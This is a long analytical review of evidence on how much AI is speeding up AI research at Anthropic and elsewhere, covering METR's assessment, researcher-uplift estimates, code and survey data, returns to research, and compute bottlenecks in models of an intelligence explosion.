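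Mowshowitz thinks the redactions suggest that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, since METR had seen what Anthropic later redacted and still settled on a figure of about two. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it probably isn't conclusive either.

METR had some reasons to be lenient and some safeguards against leniency. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free tokens. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

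METR was less cautious than Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

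### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more, because their work is only one of several inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The reasoning has three steps:

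1. Capability grows with both chips and algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms each used to add one unit of growth a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 while chips still add 1, algorithms have to add 3, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
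2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff grow at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks that the uplift needed today may be around 10.

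An uplift of 10 in this sense is greater than the gain from giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. It is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If labour has a weight of w and experiments have a weight of 1 − w, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of s requires an uplift of s^(1/w) in labour. The table applies this formula to three possible values for overall progress, assuming that chips and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the third step.

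| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour's weight is 0.7 | Uplift if it is 0.5 | Uplift if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 10 | 25 | About 210 |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubled pace, the 9 in the middle row falls to about 7. The calculation also assumes experimental compute stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can run more experiments without training bigger models. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its old trend implied, the required uplift at equal weights would be halved.

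Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as fast. The match is weak evidence, because the inputs in the table give estimates from about 5 to 39 for a doubled pace alone. The general conclusion that the uplift to researchers must be larger than the speed-up in overall progress is better supported. It holds as long as chips and experiments contribute to progress and have not grown faster.

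The speed-up could compound if faster researchers produce better models that make them faster again. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. It depends on the pace of progress continuing to rise, which METR's main analysis can't establish because it compares an average rate before October 2025 with an average rate after it. The third step of Cotra's own argument also gives a reason to doubt that the pace will keep rising. If each improvement takes more work than the last, researchers could become steadily faster while progress stays at twice its old pace.

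### Eight times the code

AI companies often report gains of their own that are far larger than twofold. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to Infobae, Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 put Claude's share of the code at over 90% for September and code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter.

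The first measure shows how much of the typing AI does, but an engineer who has to read and correct every line may save little time. The second is closer to a measure of output, but Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much research output would increase if researchers produced eight times as much code. Kwa is a researcher at METR, where not everyone agrees with the result. Suppose that before AI a researcher spent half the working day on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. In the simplest model, research output is the product of the two, each raised to the power of one half. If AI multiplies the code by 8 and doesn't help with anything else, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

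This model assumes a particular answer to the question of how well extra code can stand in for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is 0 if researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and very large if either can replace the other. The simplest model sets it at 1. The surprising part of Kwa's result is that other values hardly change the answer, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly:

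| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers soon have enough of it and spend their time on other tasks. They would produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding became enormously more productive, which would free a lot of time but add code of low value. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it, so a much smaller speed-up per hour yields the same amount. The lower value of the extra code in the first case nearly cancels the benefit of the larger speed-up per hour.

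The eightfold rise also counts against a strict bottleneck outside coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, removing all the coding time would let people do twice as many projects and so write twice as much code. An eightfold rise would be possible only if they also wrote a lot of code that no project needed.

Developers using AI may well be writing more code than they need. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a comparable task. At Kwa's central value of 1.8, eight times as much code amounts to about 4.4 times as much useful code, and the simplest model gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that half of the code might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and an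 uplift of about 1.6.

Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, in which an uplift of 2.8 would make research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. This is not far from METR's figure, which is based on different data. Kwa's estimate also fits Anthropic's statement in April that the overall speed-up from AI was well short of twofold, because Kwa was estimating the effect on each researcher.

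The method works much less well for the newer figure. With 45 times the code, the same three values of σ give uplifts of 3.7, 6.7 and 12. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is also hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that took a year to double. Unless the two figures count different things, most of the extra code probably adds little to research.

### Asking researchers, and timing them

A survey can cover all of a researcher's work, including work that produces no code. When Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan reported that an earlier survey had found a median of two and a mean above three among heavy users, but suspected that the numbers were inflated. By October, staff who answered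 informal Slack polls with emoji put the average at about 12.

Anthropic expected the true figure in March to be somewhat below four. Others doubted the survey could support any figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff answered and how long they spent on it. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

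When people estimate how much time AI saves, they also tend to count work that they would never have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

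METR found direct evidence that developers misjudge how AI affects their speed. Early in 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

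The result surprised most people who followed AI, and sceptics quoted it for a long time, but it is weak evidence about the present. The programmers were using models from early 2025, many of them had limited experience with the tools, and they knew their own code so well that an assistant could add less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already drew on newer data about developers. The error in self-assessment is still relevant. The programmers were wrong by about 40 percentage points about work they had just finished, and Anthropic's researchers answered the harder question of how much they would have done without AI.

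### Doing research and choosing it

AI's gains are largest on tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Tests like this show that AI is very good at one part of research, but a company's progress also depends on which code it decides to improve.

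Another of Anthropic's experiments came closer to a whole research project. Several Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran the tests and shared their findings. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

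Anthropic has also tried to measure models' research judgement. From sessions in early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it picked out 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave different models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then decided whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

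Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. The comparison between models is more informative, because all of them were tested on the same 129 situations. However, a judge from the same family of models may still be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that in a single week of September 2026, two leading AI companies published new figures on AI's part in their research. Anthropic estimated that month that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers more than code, but it can't be converted directly into a speedup. If Claude's 26% took no human time, researchers could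 give the other 74% about 1.35 times as much attention as before. Most of a twofold or tenfold gain would therefore have to come from work that people still lead.

OpenAI has reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to running coding models, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The rise shows that OpenAI thinks AI's help is worth diverting a lot of computing power from other uses. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how much the help adds to research output.

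The "shadow evaluations" of 2026, in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished conference papers, point the other way. The agents handled the engineering but lacked judgement, and the papers' authors rejected the agents' attempts.

This is consistent with the 97% result because the tasks differed. The agents in Anthropic's project could check their progress against a score at any point, so they could see when an idea was not working. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge that for themselves. METR's doubled pace likewise applies to well-specified tasks. The failures are compatible with a large speed-up today, because people can supply the judgement while AI does the work. One Anthropic employee described the arrangement as humans having the ideas and the models carrying them out about ten times faster than before. The failures matter more for full automation,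 which requires AI to supply the judgement as well.

Anthropic replies that AI research can still accelerate at a compounding rate if people only choose directions and check results, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. But the speed of research would then be limited by how quickly people can choose and check. Anthropic itself expects human review to become the bottleneck if its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

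### What forecasters had expected

METR's finding surprised many of the people who study this question most closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. About six weeks before METR's finding, however, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

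Forecasters who expected an intelligence explosion did better on this point. In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected that algorithms would improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27. If the first step of Cotra's argument is right, they were improving 2 to 3 times as fast by late 2026. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme.

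The most systematic earlier forecast is METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from 2025. Two groups estimated the chance that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029. AI experts gave 20%, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. A threefold speedup has not yet been shown, since METR's central estimate is twofold, for one company and one type of task. But that is a good part of the way to threefold, years before 2029, and METR would not have been surprised to find that Anthropic had already reached it. The same forecast made today should be much higher than 8%.

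Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The trend covers about six months, in which Claude probably took over the work that was easiest to delegate. The remaining work includes tasks that require the judgement agents lacked in the shadow evaluations, and the data can't show how quickly they will acquire it.

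## Whether improvements get harder to find

AI can keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of people and chips only if it gets better at research faster than research gets harder. For decades, economists have studied how quickly research gets harder, mostly in fields other than AI. They usually find that it gets harder quickly, but this is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first appears.

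### Falling research productivity

A technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers working on it times the growth each one produces, which economists call research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured both across American industries. In almost every industry, the number of researchers had risen a great deal and their productivity had fallen.

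Computer chips are the clearest case of improvements getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. But keeping up this pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year in chips and about 5% a year in crop yields. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

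Chip research became 18 times harder, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Dividing twenty by four gives returns to research (r) of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed, their number would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. For the whole economy, the same data give the r of about 0.3 that MacAskill and Moorhouse used. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so whether an explosion is possible depends on how much harder they get with each doubling of what they improve.

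The figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the growth model to the same data and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and productivity rose so smoothly together that 66 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the benefit of more researchers from the rising difficulty of research. A flaw in how Bloom and colleagues counted researchers is a more likely explanation than research having no effect. They divided national spending on intellectual property, which includes films and music, by the average pay of male graduates.

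### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Software | Data on progress | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Stockfish) | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Image recognition | One average growth rate, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | One average growth rate, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
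| Solvers for logic problems | One average growth rate, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | One average growth rate, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers publish the strength of each version and the number of test runs they complete each day, and the estimate uses the test runs to measure research effort. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23% a year) would give an r of 2.4. The full statistical model gave 0.8, a third as much, because simple division is reliable only when both quantities grow steadily. The r of 5 for computer chips also came from simple division, so it is rough too.

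For the other four, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject. They had only one growth rate to compare with it, so the answer depended partly on what they assumed beforehand. They began with a very wide range of possible values centred on 1. The data narrowed this range a lot, but in most cases it still included values both above and below 1. The one range entirely above 1, for logic solvers, is weakly supported because it relies on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted this remark into a doubling every two years.

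More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because nobody knows which researchers to count. For chess, they could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a new field the smaller group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That uncertainty alone changes the estimate of r by a factor of almost three.

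Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), give the most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, since it is the closest of the five to today's leading AI. They also cite a preliminary Epoch analysis that found r to be at least as high for language models. Their own range of about 0.5 to 2 is a reasonable reading of this evidence, but it includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

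All these estimates except the one for chess count people but not the computing power they used for experiments. If running more experiments produced some of the progress, the researchers contributed less than the estimates imply. An automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports that allowing for this cuts the effective returns at AI companies to about a third, which puts them below 1. The size of the correction depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

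### The loop as a product of three numbers

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that algorithms twice as efficient provide twice as much research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that researchers could measure. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of effort × response of capability > 1

- The return to research is r.
- The response of effort is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
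- The response of capability is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

This is the earlier test, a + b × c > 1, in a form that is easier to compare with data. There, c was the effect of more capable AI on the rate of improvement. It has two steps, since capability raises research effort (call this e) and effort raises the rate of improvement (call this d). Putting d × e in place of c and rearranging gives

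d/(1 − a) × e × b > 1

The first factor is r. In Eth and Davidson's model, e × b equals 1, so the condition simplifies back to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then fill in two of the three numbers. They assume algorithms improved about threefold a year while research staff and experimental chips also grew about threefold, which makes the return to research 1. For the response of capability to algorithms, they reuse the earlier estimate for chips, 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per 2.7-fold increase. The response of effort must then be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

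The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, 16 points below Opus 4.8, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% a point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

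On these numbers, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to reach the threshold, which is much closer than in Naam's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. The comparison is also inexact, because the 16 points are for Opus 4.8 while the survey asked about Mythos Preview.

The threshold itself moves with the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the table shows what each would imply if research inputs grew threefold a year:

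| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But inputs may have grown faster than threefold, because OpenAI now devotes far more of its research compute to running coding models. Faster growth in inputs would push the threshold back up.

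### What the November evidence changes

Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September 2026, before METR assessed Anthropic. Cotra has since estimated the uplift to Anthropic's researchers at about tenfold, and the staff's informal answers average about twelvefold. Spread over 16 points, a tenfold uplift would be about 14% a point and a twelvefold uplift about 16%, which looks like the threshold.

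Two corrections lower these figures. By October, Anthropic's researchers were using newer models than Opus 4.8, so the gap since 3.7 Sonnet was probably wider than 16 points. And uplift measures only people's work, whereas research effort also includes experiments. Cotra's own calculation gives the two equal weight, in which case a tenfold uplift raises total effort only about threefold. The table shows the gain in research effort per point, with 25 points as an invented example of a wider gap:

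| Uplift | 16 points, only labour counts | 16 points, labour counts for half | 25 points, only labour counts | 25 points, labour counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 14% | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| 12 | 16% | 8% | 10% | 5% |

These figures are averages since February 2025, and the loop may be stronger now. Suppose the uplift rose from 4 in March 2026 to 10 in October. Models had gained 16 points in at most 19 months, so at the same pace they would have gained about 6 more in those seven months. The recent gain would then be about 15% per point if only labour counts, and about 8% if labour counts for half. It would be lower if the models improved faster than that, as METR's evidence suggests, and higher if the true uplift in March was below 4.

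The loop has therefore probably strengthened during 2026. If experiments matter as much as labour, it is still well below the 15% threshold in the main calibration, but it would be just above the 7% threshold that applies if algorithms improve tenfold a year. The uplift figures come from loose polls and one researcher's calculation, so the calibration can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

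Company budgets provide a check that doesn't rely on surveys. Older estimates imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. If a company spends its money sensibly, running 1% more copies should raise research effort by 1% times the share of the research budget spent on running them. At the higher estimate, the gain per point reaches 15% only if that share is about half, and at the lower estimate, the gain would be slightly less than 15% even if the share were the entire budget. No company publishes this share, and the estimates of what a point is worth combine two studies of different tasks and older models. Still, a company that spends only a small part of its research budget on running AI is unlikely to have a self-sustaining loop.

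### Why acceleration may come in spurts

Any of the three numbers could change over time, so a loop could be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, as in the earlier example of software that can at most double its use of a chip.

A similar slowdown happens when AI improves one part of a process but not another. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and even making it free would leave a total of $50 million. A 1% saving on the improvable step cuts the total by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold improvement. The loop through that step is then less than a fifth as strong, even though the AI is as good at its work as before. It would recover only if AI also learned to improve the other step.

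Model design may be the part of AI research that lags, because new designs are expensive to test, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

METR found a limit of this kind within a single task. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but almost stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from one run, so the exact point at which they stalled is unreliable.

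In Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model of AI research (2026), easy improvements are like apples on low branches, which agents pick quickly and with little effort. Once those are gone, further searching yields far less.

If this is right, it weakens forecasts that rely on millions of copies of one system, since the extra copies would mostly search where the improvements they could find have already been found. It has less bearing on what happens when the AI itself improves. A better model may find improvements that earlier models could not, and progress would then come in a burst after each new model, followed by a lull. Whether progress accelerates overall depends on whether each new model makes more improvements possible than it took to create that model.

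### Narrow and broad capability

The three-number condition covers only narrow capabilities, which could accelerate while broad ones slow down. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Time taken | Gain in broad capability | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 10% | 0.83% |
| Second | 9 months | 7% | 0.78% |
| Third | 6.75 months | 4.9% | 0.73% |

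In this scenario, algorithms improve faster and faster, but each doubling helps less with other work, and broad capability grows more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if larger training runs are enough to make AI better than people at tuning algorithms, while other skills lack suitable training data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, which makes this gap plausible. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic also comes from well-specified tasks, so it can't show that broad capability is growing at the same pace.

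The split might not last, because an AI that searches only for better benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either would help with the work that has too little training data. But Cunningham and colleagues doubt that current research agents can make this kind of breakthrough, so a narrow loop may have to run for some time before it broadens, if it ever does.

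### A reproduction number for research

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects, and the disease spreads when it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

The letter a stands for how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that potential that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. When the number calculated from these three is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. When it is below 1, the improvement's effects fade.

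With constant values, this condition is the same as the one on the product of three numbers, although Burtsev derived it differently. Separating out χ is useful because it covers the losses Lambert describes, such as agents' work that nobody has time to check. A company could strengthen its loop by reviewing the AI's work more efficiently, even if the AI stayed the same.

Burtsev also accounts for the delay before an improvement leads to better research, which limits how fast the loop can run. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an initial advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers or chips a company adds. If the reproduction number is just above 1, the advantage grows so slowly that outsiders could mistake it for ordinary progress.

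In the simplest version of the model, adding people or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence for or against a self-sustaining loop. This applies to METR's main finding as well. A doubled pace shows that AI is helping a great deal, but the gain could be a one-time one. Better evidence of a loop would be that each new generation of AI adds proportionately more to research than the last, after allowing for the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

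A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. In Burtsev's simulations, AI that contributes nothing to its own development reaches broad human-level competence after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. A weak loop that never reaches the threshold shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, and the strongest loop shortens them to 4.5 and 5 years. Burtsev chose the loop strengths to illustrate different outcomes and did not estimate them from data, so these results are not forecasts. In every simulation, progress also slows again near a fixed limit that only a new kind of AI could raise.

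The model's most original result is that a group of companies can have a reproduction number above 1 even if each company's own number is below 1, because they learn from one another through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose three equal companies each have a number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains 0.25 from each of the other two. The group's number is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so improvements grow as they circulate. A calibration based on Anthropic alone could therefore miss a self-sustaining loop across the industry. Secrecy would weaken such a loop, although a secretive company could still exceed 1 on its own.

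## Whether computing power limits the speed-up

Forecasts of a software-only explosion assume that more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of experimental compute. The more research depends on experiments, the weaker the self-improvement loop becomes. Estimates of the loop's strength at Anthropic fell by about half when experiments counted for as much as labour.

### Substitutes and complements

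Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. In AI research, thinking and computing power could plausibly be either. Aschenbrenner expected AI researchers to get far more out of the same chips, which would make thinking a substitute for computing power. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas in expensive training runs, which makes the two complements.

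The elasticity of substitution (σ), which Kwa used for code and other research work, also measures this. The table shows how much total research effort rises when a company gets more researchers but no more experimental compute. Thinking and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | None |
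| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.8 (weak complements) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.5 (stronger complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A hundredfold increase in researchers raises research effort 35-fold in the top row and only twofold in the bottom row. Whenever σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise effort only up to a limit, but that limit may be high. At σ = 0.8, effort could still rise 16-fold, enough for a large burst of progress before the shortage of compute stopped effort from growing.

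### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case implies for an explosion on fixed chips. In terms of the returns to research (r), their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1 divided by labour's weight (above 2 if thinking and compute have equal weight) |
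| Below 1 | Improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve |

The last condition is very hard to meet, because progress in a field that met it could explode with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find the condition fairly implausible. The usual threshold of r = 1 therefore applies only if thinking and compute are substitutes.

The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more its compute per employee should rise in response. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, so σ is about 2.6 and compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

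This calculation treats an hour of chip time as equally useful in every year. But the leading models also grew, and an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may be of little use for a large one in 2024. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the leading models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if people could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions.

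Better algorithms do not relieve the shortage of computing power in the second version. They reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, but they also improve the leading model by the same factor, so the company can run no more experiments near the leading model's size than before.

Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, the answer should not have changed when they accounted for the size of training runs, and it changed completely. The second assumes that companies always use a third as much compute for research as for training, a guess based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.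 Some of the other data are also rough. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements.

Even perfect data from those years would leave some doubt, because compute per employee was rising. In a software-only explosion, the amount of thinking would grow much faster than the compute available for experiments, and no company has yet operated that way for long.

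More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that experiments limit research less than the company expected. In April 2026, it estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift to researchers, ten times what its staff reported. In the formula used earlier to convert a faster pace into an uplift, that estimate gives labour a weight of about 0.3. By the time METR found that the pace had doubled, staff put their uplift at about 12-fold, which gives labour a weight of about 0.4. The difference between the two weights is small, and the staff polls are rough evidence. The difference would also shrink if Anthropic had expanded its experimental compute faster than before.

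How much computing power limits the speed-up depends a lot on how small an experiment can be and still be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the real one, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from small experiments as constant. If AI systems doing research became much better at this than people, computing power would limit progress less. But small experiments can't reveal an improvement that works only in large models.

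### Improvements that need large training runs

Some of the most important improvements in AI seem to be of this kind. An earlier study by Ho and other researchers estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half of the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would predict almost 22 times.

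They then trained models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design for language models, grew with the amount of compute. It was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 gave these results:

| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the early transformer | 352-fold |
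| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

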